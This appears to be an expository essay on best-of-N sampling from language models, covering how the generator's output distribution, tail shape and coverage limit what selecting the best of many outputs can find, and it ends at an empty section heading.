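# How a model's sampling distribution limits what selecting the best of many outputs can find

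## The value of possible outputs and the quality of sampled outputs

A language model is a program that takes a text prompt, assigns probabilities to the possible continuations and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt usually give different outputs, and one is often better than the other. Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs independently, scores each of them and keeps the one with the highest score. This takes more computation but no further training. OpenAI reported that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, keeping the best of 64 answers beat training the model by reinforcement learning. This may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites than one could.

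The *generator* that produces the outputs is the model together with its prompt and its decoding settings, which are the rules for turning the model's probabilities into text. A new prompt makes a new generator, even with the same model. The *selector* scores the outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. It might be a panel of customers, a program that checks proofs, or a reward model, a second model that predicts how good people would find an output. An output's *value* is how good it really is. A selector's score can differ from the value, which causes separate problems, but the points below hold even for a selector that scores perfectly.

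In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, for new products that college students might buy for $50 or less. If a firm draws 1,000 such ideas and develops the best one, the average idea hardly matters, because the firm can easily discard the bad ones. Terwiesch and colleagues treat the quality of each idea as a random draw from a "parent distribution", and they point out that such a firm should want high variance. The same goes for a mathematician who draws 1,000 attempts at a proof, because 999 failures matter little if one attempt is right.

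All this depends on very good outputs being among the 1,000. Some possible product idea would found an industry, but a search through many ideas may not find it, because the firm can choose only from the ideas its generator produces. The generator could put so little probability on the great ideas that a billion draws would miss them.

### Heavy and light tails

How far the best of 1,000 draws can exceed a typical one depends on the upper tail of the distribution of value, meaning the probability P(V > v) that a draw's value V exceeds some high level v. A heavy tail falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, e^(tv) · P(V > v) goes to infinity as v grows, for every t > 0, which is the standard definition and the one used in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). A light tail, such as the normal distribution's, falls at least as fast as some exponential.

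The simplest heavy tail is a power law, P(V > v) = v^(-a) for v ≥ 1, and the tail is heavier when a is smaller. With a = 1, half of the outputs worth more than 100 are worth more than 200, half of those are worth more than 400, and so on. With an exponential tail, P(V > v) = e^(-(v-1)), by contrast, only 37% of the outputs worth more than 100 are worth more than 101.

Strictly speaking, the value of a model's outputs cannot have a heavy-tailed distribution, because a model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, and one of them must be the most valuable. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This looser definition is the useful one for someone who draws 1,000 outputs.

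### Why values need a reference measure

Whether the values of ideas, papers or companies are heavy-tailed depends on how much each possible output counts. This weighting is called the *reference measure*, and the share of outputs with value above v can't be defined without it. One could count every text of a given length equally, weight each text by how often experts would write it, or use the record of past projects, which funders have already filtered. The tails can be quite different under these weightings, even though the value of each output stays the same.

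*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes to measure how strongly a process optimizes by the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one it reached. That share is defined only relative to a measure on the space of outcomes. Yudkowsky's example is randomly reordering the letters in a book, which would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Among the plays that working dramatists write, a play that good is rare, but far less so. Yudkowsky also notes that people tend to take their own minds as the baseline, so a solution obvious to a human does not seem improbable, although a chimpanzee would struggle to find it.

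Kwa and colleagues came close to showing the effect in practice. They examined the scores that one reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to two sets of texts. For 30,000 sequences of uniformly random tokens (the word fragments from which models build text), the upper tail of the scores was ambiguous, and an outlier in one plot could point to a heavy tail. For 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a small chat model, the scores looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed. This is at best a demonstration, because the random sequences were also much longer and a reward model's scores are not the outputs' values. Still, the same reward model scored both sets, and the evidence about the tail changed with the texts.

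The selector scores outputs drawn from the generator, so its results depend on the *sampled quality distribution*, the distribution of value among that generator's outputs, rather than on any of these reference measures. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a language model as mapping each prompt to a probability distribution over responses, which a reward model turns into a distribution of rewards for that prompt.

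They also convert each reward into a percentile, the probability that a fresh draw from the same generator would score lower. If there are no ties, these percentiles are evenly spread for every generator, good or bad, so the best of 1,000 draws always has a median percentile of 0.5^(1/1000), or about 99.93%. The reward at that percentile depends on the generator's upper tail.

### From the reference tail to the sampled tail

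Reweighting one distribution to get the other is an old method in statistics. *On Size Biased Kumaraswamy Distribution* (2016) traces it to Ronald Fisher, who used it to model data collection that picks up some cases more readily than others, and to C. R. Rao, who later generalized it. In *Size bias for one and all*, Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman (2013) multiply the probability of each value x by a weight h(x), then divide by the average weight so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

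Take a reference measure with the tail P(V > v) = v^(-a). Its density is a · v^(-a-1). The generator's relative weight on outputs of value v is its probability for them divided by the probability they have under the reference measure. (Two outputs of equal value may have very different weights, but only the average weight at each value counts.) Suppose this relative weight falls in proportion to v^(-b). Density times weight is then proportional to v^(-(a+b)-1). The total must be 1, which makes the density (a+b) · v^(-(a+b)-1), and integrating from v upward gives the sampled tail:

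P(V > v) = v^(-(a+b))

So the exponents add. The sampled tail is still heavy, but it can be far thinner than the reference tail.

With a = 1, b = 2 and N = 1,000, sampling from the generator instead of the reference measure lowers the median value of the best draw from about 1,440 to about 11. The comparison uses medians because at a = 1 the mean value under the reference measure is infinite, and so is the mean of the best draw. For a tail v^(-c), where c is 1 for the reference measure and 3 for the generator, all 1,000 draws stay below a level m with probability (1 - m^(-c))^1000. This probability is one half when m^(-c) ≈ 0.000693, so the median is about 1,443^(1/c). The chance that any of the generator's 1,000 outputs reaches 1,440 is about one in three million.

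Wentworth (2021), in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling*, gives a reason to expect a weight that falls roughly as steeply as v^(-2). He considers an employer who wants people with many independent skills. If half of all people pass each test, only one in 2^k passes k tests, and about 34 tests exhaust the world's population. The same applies to outputs that must get many things right. Suppose that each further thing an output gets right doubles its value, and that half of the reference outputs that reach each step also get the next thing right. That gives a = 1. If the generator's outputs get the next thing right only one time in eight, its sampled tail has exponent 3, which means b = 2. The generator's outputs are then a quarter as likely as the reference outputs to get each next thing right, so they are about a million times less likely to complete the ten steps that take an output to a value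 of about 1,000.

The weight can also fall exponentially with value, which makes the sampled tail light however heavy the reference tail was. If the weight is zero above some value, the sampled tail ends there. Arratia and colleagues note that a zero weight removes those values from the distribution, so no number of draws can produce them. The table compares the cases for a reference tail of v^(-1).

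| Relative weight on outputs of value v | Sampled tail | Median best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| the same at every value | v^(-1), heavy | about 1,440 |
| falls as v^(-2) | v^(-3), heavy | about 11 |
| falls as e^(-v/10) | light | about 28 |
| the same up to 20, zero above | ends at 20 | just under 20 |

At 1,000 draws, the third row beats the second even though its tail is light. Its exponential weight declines slowly, so it reduces the probability of moderate values only a little, and 1,000 draws do not reach values high enough for the second row's heavier tail to make up the difference. At a million draws the order is reversed, with about 113 for the power-law weight and about 79 for the exponential one. How well best-of-N does at a realistic N therefore depends not only on whether the tail is heavy but also on how fast it declines over the range that N draws can reach.

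Selection is also a reweighting of the same kind. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the probability density of the output best-of-N returns is the generator's own density times N · Q^(N-1), where Q is the percentile of the output's score. This factor is largest for the top-scoring outputs, where it equals N, so best-of-1,000 can make a superb output at most 1,000 times as likely as it was in a single draw. In the worked example, the generator gives outputs worth 1,000 only three millionths of their reference weight, and a factor of 1,000 would raise that to only three thousandths.

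### When the weight rises with value

The derivation also allows b to be negative. A skilled generator may produce good outputs more often than the reference measure does, and its advantage may grow with the value of the output. For example, if one reference output in four gets each further thing right, and value doubles each time as before, then a = 2. If the generator succeeds one time in two, its relative weight doubles with each further thing right, so it rises in proportion to v. The sampled tail is then v^(-1), which is heavier than the reference tail of v^(-2), and the median best of 1,000 rises from about 38 under the reference measure to about 1,440.

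Arratia and colleagues call weighting in proportion to value "size bias" and show that it never lowers the probability of exceeding any level. It requires a reference distribution with a finite mean, so it cannot apply at a = 1. More generally, b must be greater than -a, or the weighted total is infinite. A generator can outperform a heavy-tailed reference, but there is a limit to how fast its advantage can keep growing.

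The product ideas are a real example of a rising weight. Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 GPT-4 ideas with 200 that students on an MBA course had produced in 2021, before such tools were common. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea by how likely they were to buy the product. Of the 40 best ideas, 35 came from GPT-4. With the students' ideas as the reference measure, GPT-4's relative weight was therefore 7 in the top tenth (35 ideas to 5) and about 0.85 in the rest (165 to 195). Better writing probably doesn't explain the advantage, because the students' ideas got nearly the same ratings after a model rewrote them in GPT-4's style.

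The study cannot show how far up this advantage extends. Its ratings run from 0 to 1, so they could not show a heavy tail if there were one, and the best 40 of 400 is a much milder selection than the best of 1,000. Half of the GPT-4 ideas also came from a prompt that included six successful ideas from earlier classes. The averages were 46% and 49% for the two GPT-4 sets and 40% for the students, with similar standard deviations, so an upward shift of the whole distribution might produce most of the result. If both distributions were normal with equal spread, the relative weight would rise exponentially with value even though the sampled tail would be light.

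### Variety of content and spread of quality

The "diversity" of a generator's outputs can mean how much they differ in content or how much they differ in quality. Outputs can vary in one way without varying in the other. For example, a generator could propose 1,000 equally dull products, each for a different need. Another could write 1,000 proofs of the same theorem by the same method, most of them wrong and a few right.

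Terwiesch and colleagues keep the two separate: quality belongs to a single idea, while diversity belongs to a set. They measured diversity by turning each idea into a list of numbers that captures its meaning (an embedding) and computing how close the ideas in a set lie to each other. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser come out close together, and a strap for hanging a water bottle on a backpack lies far from both. By this measure GPT-4's ideas were substantially more alike than the students'. Yet the standard deviation of quality was about the same, so the model's set had lost variety of content and kept its spread of quality. (A standard deviation describes the bulk of a distribution better than its tail, and each of the two GPT-4 sets had only 100 ideas.)

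With a perfect selector, the value of the best of N independent draws depends only on the sampled quality distribution, so two generators with the same quality distribution do equally well even if one keeps repeating a single theme. A firm that wants a portfolio of ideas benefits directly from variety. For a firm that keeps one idea, variety matters only through its effect on quality. A generator that stops producing some kinds of output loses its upper tail only if the best outputs were of those kinds.

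*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) shows that which models rank as more diverse can depend on the measure. It compares models trained on human preferences with base models, which have had no such training, and with models that have only learned to imitate example answers. The preference-trained models often score lower on measures of diversity that ignore quality. But they score higher than both other groups on "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety only among outputs that pass a quality threshold, probably because much of a base model's variety is among low-quality outputs. However, counting different outputs above a threshold does not measure how good the best one is. A model could produce more outputs above the threshold, with more variety among them, while its very best outputs became rarer.

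## How the best of N samples grows with N

If F(v) is the probability that one draw has a value of at most v, then the probability that N independent draws all have values of at most v is F(v)^N. As a rule of thumb, the best of them is near the value that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N, because on average one of the N draws exceeds it. This value is ln N if a draw exceeds v with probability e^(-v), and N^(1/a) if that probability is v^(-a).

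A classical theorem limits how differently the best draw can behave. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use it to analyse best-of-N. If the best draw has a limiting distribution at all, after a shift and rescaling to suit N, that distribution has one of three shapes. Light tails such as the normal and the exponential lead to the Gumbel distribution, power laws lead to the Fréchet, and tails that end at a ceiling, such as the beta distribution's, lead to the Weibull. (The match with "light" and "heavy" is imperfect, since the lognormal has a heavy tail and still leads to the Gumbel.)

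### Four growth laws

For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the expected best of N draws is at most s·√(2 ln N). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a short argument that works here too. Let M be the best of the draws and t any positive number. Jensen's inequality gives e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)]. The largest of N positive terms cannot exceed their sum, so E[e^(tM)] is at most N times the average of e^(tX) for a single draw X, which is e^(t²s²/2) for a normal. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

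E[M] ≤ (ln N)/t + t·s²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/s, where it equals s·√(2 ln N).

This bound shows how slowly the best draw improves, but it is a poor estimate at ordinary N. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". With s = 1, it gives 2.15 at N = 10 and 3.72 at N = 1,000, while the true values are 1.54 and 3.24. There is no simple exact formula, so people integrate numerically. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, does this for the expected gap between the best and worst draws, which by symmetry is twice the expected best. Halving his figures gives 1.539 for 10 draws and 2.508 for 100. The formula (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)^4, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, comes within 0.01 of the true value at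 every N in the table below. For any other normal distribution, the expected best is the standard normal value multiplied by the standard deviation, plus the mean.

For an exponential distribution, the expected best of N samples can be calculated exactly. Suppose the samples are the lifetimes of N light bulbs, each with probability e^(-v) of lasting longer than v. The best sample is the lifetime of the last bulb to fail. While k bulbs are burning, the average wait for the next failure is 1/k, however long they have already burned. The expected best is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, or about ln N + 0.577, so each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 to it. The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which is also the mean of the Gumbel distribution, and *Extreme Value Theory 3* uses it to calculate the expected maximum for light-tailed distributions.

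A Pareto distribution is the power law of the previous section. The probability that all N draws stay below m, (1 - m^(-a))^N, is close to exp(-N·m^(-a)). Substituting m = N^(1/a)·x gives exp(-x^(-a)), which does not depend on N, so the whole distribution of the best draw stretches in proportion to N^(1/a). For a above 1, its mean is about Γ(1 - 1/a)·N^(1/a), where Γ is the gamma function. For a = 3, the constant is 1.35, and each tenfold increase in N multiplies the expected best by about 2.15.

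If values have a ceiling, the best draw levels off as it approaches that ceiling. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the density of the best of N at score u as N·u^(N-1), which has mean N/(N+1). The approach is slower if draws become rarer near the ceiling. For example, if the chance of landing within x of the ceiling is x³, the gap shrinks as N^(-1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many draws.

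The table gives the expected best draw. The units are arbitrary, so the comparison that matters is down each column.

| N | Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, a = 3 | Pareto, a = 3, capped at 20 | Uniform, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.93 | 2.95 | 2.94 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.19 | 6.29 | 6.17 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.49 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 0.999 |
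| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.79 | 29.2 | 19.1 | 0.9999 |

Jacobson and colleagues note that additional draws have diminishing returns. This holds even for the heavy tail. One more draw raises the expected best by the integral of F(v)^N·(1 - F(v)) over all v, which falls as N grows for any distribution. In the Pareto column, the expected best rises by about 0.037 per extra draw between 10 and 100 draws and by about 0.0017 between 1,000 and 10,000, although the total gain is much larger over the second range.

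Luck also matters far more with a heavy tail. At N = 1,000, in 80% of searches, the best normal draw falls between 2.8 and 3.7, while the best Pareto draw falls between about 7.6 and 21. Two people who run the same Pareto search can easily get results that differ by a factor of two.

### A heavy tail with a cap

The fifth column uses the Pareto distribution with a = 3, but any draw above 20 is reduced to 20. Such a cap would apply if a test suite had a maximum score, or if a problem's best solution were only 20 times as good as a mediocre one.

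Up to 1,000 draws, the cap makes little difference. The expected best roughly doubles from 10 draws to 100 and again from 100 to 1,000. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 55%, to 19.1. At 100,000 draws it is 20.0, against 63 without the cap, and more draws don't help after that. Growth slows at around 8,000 draws because one draw in 8,000 reaches the cap of 20. Someone who stopped at 1,000 draws and extended the curve would expect 100 times as many draws to triple or quadruple the result, but the increase would be only about 60%.

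### When spread beats average

The same laws give a way to choose between two generators. Suppose a consistent generator produces normally distributed outputs with mean value 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and an erratic one produces normally distributed outputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a single draw, the consistent generator is the better choice because its mean is higher.

| N | Expected best, consistent generator | Expected best, erratic generator |
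|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.62 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 2.93 | 3.85 |

The two generators' best samples are equally good at about 27 draws each, and beyond that the erratic generator's best is better. The consistent generator would need about 150,000 draws to match the erratic generator's best of 1,000, and roughly 100 million to match the erratic one's best of 10,000.

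The rescaling gives a general rule for normal distributions. Let e(N) be the expected best of N standard normal draws, and let r be the difference in means divided by the difference in standard deviations. The generator with the lower mean and wider spread has the higher expected best once e(N) exceeds r, which here is 1/0.5 = 2. The number of draws needed grows very fast with r, from about 4 for r = 1 to 27 for r = 2, 450 for r = 3 and 18,000 for r = 4. So at practical N, a wider spread can make up for a modest deficit in the mean but not a large one.

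Yano and colleagues derive a shortcut, e^(r²/2), for a related problem that compares the scores of right and wrong answers. For r = 2 it gives about 7 draws instead of 27, because it replaces e(N) with √(2 ln N), which overstates the expected maximum of a small sample. They describe the shortcut as a leading-order estimate, and it is too rough for choosing N when N is only a few dozen.

If two generators' scores are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, the one with the higher mean has the higher expected best score at every N, as was roughly the case with GPT-4's product ideas and the students'. For other distributions, one can compare the score that each generator exceeds once in N samples on average. A generator with a power-law upper tail eventually overtakes any with a normal one, whatever their means, though the N required may be far beyond any budget.

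### Measured reward distributions

Nearly all the measurements are of reward-model scores. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examine the upper tail most closely, in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They took two partial answers to a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, completed each one 5,000 times, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the results.

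The scores as a whole were only roughly normal, with skewed and irregular middles, but the top 20% fitted a normal curve much better. Li and colleagues plotted the observed scores against those a normal curve would predict at the same ranks, and measured how close the points came to a straight line (R², where 1 is a perfect fit). In the two cases, R² was 0.9957 and 0.9989 for the top 20%, compared with 0.9851 and 0.9707 for the full sets. The scores for nine more partial answers, to randomly chosen AIME questions, looked similar. Some had several humps in the middle, but all had a normal-looking upper tail.

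This is decent evidence that best-of-N on these scores follows the normal column of the table over the sampled range. However, the R² values are less impressive than they look. This kind of plot compares two lists sorted in ascending order, so a high R² is easy to get, and with 1,000 points in the top fifth, the few highest scores barely affect it.

Other measurements disagree about the overall shape of the distribution. In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) drew 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school mathematics problems and found two humps, which they fitted with a mixture of two normal distributions. In *BEACON* (2025), scores pooled over many prompts look roughly normal, with separate curves for correct and incorrect answers, but individual prompts vary and some have irregular lower tails. These tails do not harm best-of-N, because it discards those outputs.

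The two humps matter more. Faria and Smith point out that the component with the larger standard deviation determines the best draw at large N, but supplies only its share of the draws. If one draw in ten came from the erratic generator above and the other nine from the consistent one, the erratic generator's best draw would overtake the consistent one's only after about 1,600 draws, rather than 27.

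Yano and colleagues had the largest collection, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, scored by several reward models. They fitted the three limiting families to the scores of Pythia-12B's responses to a set of mathematics problems and judged the fits reasonable.

None of this settles whether the *value* of outputs has a light tail. The normal shape may come from the reward model. Faria and Smith suspect that the two humps arise because its training pushes preferred and rejected responses apart, and that each hump looks normal because a neural network's prediction is the sum of many small contributions. The scale of the scores also matters. In the usual training method, the difference between two scores sets the odds that a person prefers one response to the other, so a score resembles a logarithm. If an output's value were e raised to its score, and scores were normal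 with standard deviation 1, value would have a heavy, lognormal tail. The best of 1,000 outputs would then be worth about 25 times a typical one, even though the scores would still have a light tail. The tests also mostly cover small models on mathematics problems with known answers, which differ considerably from open-ended work such as product design.

### Extrapolating from a few draws

If the upper tail is normal, a few samples are enough to predict the best of many. Li and colleagues use these predictions to decide which partial answers should get more samples.

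1. Draw a small pilot sample of m outputs and score them.
2. Keep the top 10% of the scores and compute their mean and standard deviation. (The method assumes that the top 20% is normal, but uses only the upper half of that to stay clear of irregularities at the boundary.)
3. Find the normal distribution whose top 10% would have this mean and standard deviation. Its standard deviation is 2.43 times that of the top scores, and its mean is 1.755 of these larger standard deviations below theirs.
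4. Multiply the fitted standard deviation by e(N) and add the fitted mean.

Suppose the top tenth of a pilot sample has mean 8 and standard deviation 0.5. The fitted normal then has mean about 5.87 and standard deviation about 1.22, and the predicted best of 1,000 is 5.87 + 1.22 × 3.24, or about 9.8. The fitted mean may be far from the average of the whole pilot sample, because the method uses only the top tenth of the scores.

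Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 - δ, the prediction differs from the true expected best by no more than

c · { √( ln N · ln(1/δ) / m ) + (1 - α/2)^N }

α is the share of the distribution that is normal (0.2 in the experiments), and c is a constant that depends on α, the tail's standard deviation and a bound on the scores' typical size. The pilot sample must also be large enough relative to ln(1/δ).

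The first term comes from errors in the fitted mean and standard deviation. Both errors shrink as 1/√m, but the prediction multiplies the error in the standard deviation by e(N), which grows like √(2 ln N). Quadrupling the pilot sample size m therefore halves this term, while going from N = 100 to N = 10,000 raises it by only about 40%. The second term accounts for the chance that all N draws miss the part of the distribution that the method models. With α = 0.2, it is 0.9^N, which is below 0.00003 at N = 100.

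The guarantee is weaker in practice than it appears from the formula. In the main experiments the pilot samples had only 20 to 65 draws, so the method estimated a mean and a standard deviation from two to about seven scores. The proof does not give a value for c, so a user cannot work out from it how large the error is at that size. More importantly, the bound assumes that the tail is exactly normal above the threshold, however far out the prediction goes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that predicting beyond the observed scores requires some assumption about the tail. They also note that an earlier method, which smooths the observed scores without assuming a shape, extrapolates poorly.

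### What a sample cannot show about the tail

A sample of m draws contains almost no information about events much rarer than 1/m. An output with probability 1/(10m) is missing from about 90% of such samples, and even one with probability 3/m is missing from about 5%. After 5,000 draws, a kind of output that has never appeared could still have a probability of 0.06%, in which case it would turn up about 60 times in 100,000 draws.

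A heavy tail and a capped one can look alike in a sample. With the Pareto distribution and the cap at 20, there is an 88% chance that none of 1,000 draws reaches 20. In that case, the capped and uncapped generators could have produced the same 1,000 values, and no statistical method could tell them apart from those values. Yet the expected best of 100,000 draws is 20 with the cap and 63 without it.

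Even when the tail is known to be a power law, the growth of the best sample is hard to predict, because the exponent a is hard to estimate from a few extreme values. An estimate of a = 3 from 10 such values has a standard error of about 1. The best of N samples grows roughly as N^(1/a), which for a million draws is 1,000 if a is 2 and about 32 if a is 4.

A sample can also look normal when the model occasionally produces a much better output. Suppose that 9,999 outputs in 10,000 have normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the remaining one is a breakthrough with a value of 100. A sample of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing no breakthroughs, and its upper tail would then fit a normal curve about as well as any real normal sample. The method above would predict a value of about 3.85 for the best of 10,000, but there is a 63% chance that the best value is 100.

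## How rare an output can be and still be found

The chance that N independent draws all miss an output of probability p is (1 - p)^N, which is close to e^(-pN) when p is small. Setting this equal to an acceptable risk d gives the number of draws needed:

N ≈ ln(1/d) / p

To have a 95% chance of drawing an output of probability p at least once, a model needs about ln(1/0.05)/p draws, or 3/p. An output with a probability of one in a million therefore takes about three million draws. Raising the chance to 99.9% increases this only to 6.9 million, but an output ten times rarer takes ten times as many draws.

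Someone who can recognise a good output need not decide in advance how many outputs to draw. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that drawing until a checker accepts an output takes 1/s draws on average, where s is the total probability of the outputs the checker accepts. If s is one in a million, half of all searches end within about 693,000 draws, but about one in twenty takes more than three million.

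Because s is a total, the probability of any single text matters little. A proof might have a vast number of acceptable wordings, each very unlikely, and still turn up quickly. But s falls fast when an output must get many things right, as in Wentworth's example of independent skills. A 20-step proof has a probability of about one in a million if the model gets each step right half the time, and about one in a trillion if it gets each right a quarter of the time.

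A language model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides by the total. Since e raised to any finite score is positive, every text has some probability, unless a decoding setting such as top-p discards unlikely tokens. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) point out in *Large Language Monkeys* that a model that gives every text some probability would solve every task with unlimited samples, so the practical question is whether a feasible budget is enough. At one cent per draw, a 95% chance of finding a proof costs about $30,000 if the proof has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each draw, and about $30 billion if the chance is one in a trillion.

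### The coverage profile

These costs apply to a known p, but nobody usually knows how likely a model is to produce the outputs they want. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead compare the generator with a "comparison policy", which is any other way of answering the same prompts, such as asking an expert. Suppose the expert gives one of three answers:

| Answer | Expert's probability | Generator's probability | Ratio |
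|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 90 |
| B | 8% | 0.01% | 800 |
| C | 2% | 0.0001% | 20,000 |

The coverage failure at level M is the share of the expert's answers that the generator is at least M times less likely than the expert to give. In this example, it is 10% at M = 100, because B and C both have ratios above 100, and 2% at M = 1,000. The coverage profile is this failure as a function of M, so lower values are better despite the name.

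Chen, Huang and colleagues use the profile to bound how well best-of-N does. Suppose that the value of each answer lies between 0 and 1 and the selector scores it perfectly. If the coverage failure at level M is at most one half, and

N ≥ 2M · ln(1/ε)

then the expected value of the best-of-N answer falls short of the expert's by at most the coverage failure at level M plus ε. In the example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, 921 draws guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.11. With M = 1,000, about 9,200 draws guarantee at most 0.03.

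To see why for a single prompt, suppose we accept each of the generator's draws with probability equal to its ratio divided by M, or with certainty if the ratio is above M. Each draw then has at least a 1/(2M) chance of acceptance, because answers with ratios below M make up at least half of the expert's answers. The chance of rejecting all N draws is therefore at most e^(-N/(2M)), which is at most ε. The first accepted answer is distributed like the expert's, except that answers with ratios above M appear too rarely, and the resulting error is at most the coverage failure. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring draw, so its answer scores at least as high as the accepted one.

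A matching lower bound holds for any generator, comparison policy and N of at least 2: on some task, best-of-N falls short of the comparison policy by at least half the coverage failure at level 2N. In the example, suppose N = 400 and only B and C are correct. The expert succeeds 10% of the time. The generator produces B or C with probability 0.0101% per draw, so 400 draws include a correct answer only about 4% of the time.

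The second result concerns the worst possible task, so poor coverage doesn't prove that best-of-N will fail on a particular task. The generator may produce correct answers that the expert never gives. The profile also counts exact texts, so a model that expresses the expert's idea in different words can appear to have missed it.

The training data also matter, because a model learns to imitate them. Suppose a tenth of the answers in the data are correct, and the model's coverage failure relative to the data is 0.5% at level 100. Its coverage failure relative to the correct answers is then at most 5% at level 1,000. In general, if one in k answers in the data is correct, both the level and the bound on the failure are multiplied by k.

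Developers usually measure pretraining by a model's average prediction loss, which is a poor guide to coverage. The loss tracks the KL divergence from the data to the model, which is the average of ln(data probability / model probability) over texts from the data. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that the coverage failure at level N is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N - 1 + 1/N). If the divergence is 5, this bound guarantees a failure of at most 10% only when N is at least about 10^22. When they trained small models to find paths through graphs, the KL divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. At large N, coverage better predicted whether N draws would contain a correct path. These tasks were synthetic, but a change in the probability of rare outputs may barely affect an average, even when a large search depends on those outputs.

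### How far best-of-N moves from the generator

KL divergence also measures how much selection changes the distribution of outputs. Best-of-N multiplies the probability density of an output by N · u^(N-1), where u is the percentile of its score. The KL divergence from the generator is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs that best-of-N returns, or ln N + (N-1) · E[ln u]. The best percentile has density N · u^(N-1), which gives E[ln u] = -1/N, so the divergence is:

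ln N - (N-1)/N

This is 1.4 for N = 10, 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 12.8 for a million.

The calculation assumes that no two draws tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although earlier work had treated it as exact. Its counterexample is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large N is, best-of-N can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the N draws.

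Best-of-N therefore stays fairly close to the generator, and a tenfold increase in N adds at most about 2.3 to the divergence. Beirami and colleagues explain that people want a small divergence because it suggests that the model keeps its other abilities. A small divergence can still bring a large gain in value. For the Pareto distribution with a = 3, going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises the expected best from 2.95 to 13.5, while the bound on the divergence rises from 1.4 to 5.9.

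Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely, and for rare outputs this limit is much more informative than the bound on divergence. A divergence of 5.9 would be enough to raise a one-in-a-million output to a probability of 48%, but best-of-1,000 can raise it only to 0.1%. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a much larger bound, N - 1 - ln N, for the divergence measured in the opposite direction. This bound is about 992 at N = 1,000 because best-of-N almost never returns the generator's ordinary outputs.

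### Repeated attempts at many tasks

Researchers have measured how often models find rare correct answers on sets of tasks with automatic checks. If a model solves task i with probability p_i in one attempt, then its pass@k on that task is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 - (1 - p_i)^k

Pass@k for a set of tasks, also known as coverage, is the average of pass@k over the tasks. To estimate it, Brown and colleagues make n attempts at each task, count the successes, and calculate the probability that k attempts chosen at random from the n include a success. If one of ten attempts at a task succeeds, for example, the estimated pass@5 for that task is 50%. The method works only for k up to n.

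"Large Language Monkeys" (2024) tested several open models with up to 10,000 attempts per task. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the programming problems in CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Pythia-160M, which is much smaller, went from 0.27% to 57% on the competition mathematics problems in MATH, though some of that gain may come from guessing, because only the final answer had to be right. On SWE-bench Lite, which asks models to fix real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

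The extra attempts were sometimes good value. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39.

None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. The models' true success rates on these problems could be one in 20,000 or one in a trillion.

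### Why average coverage rises slowly

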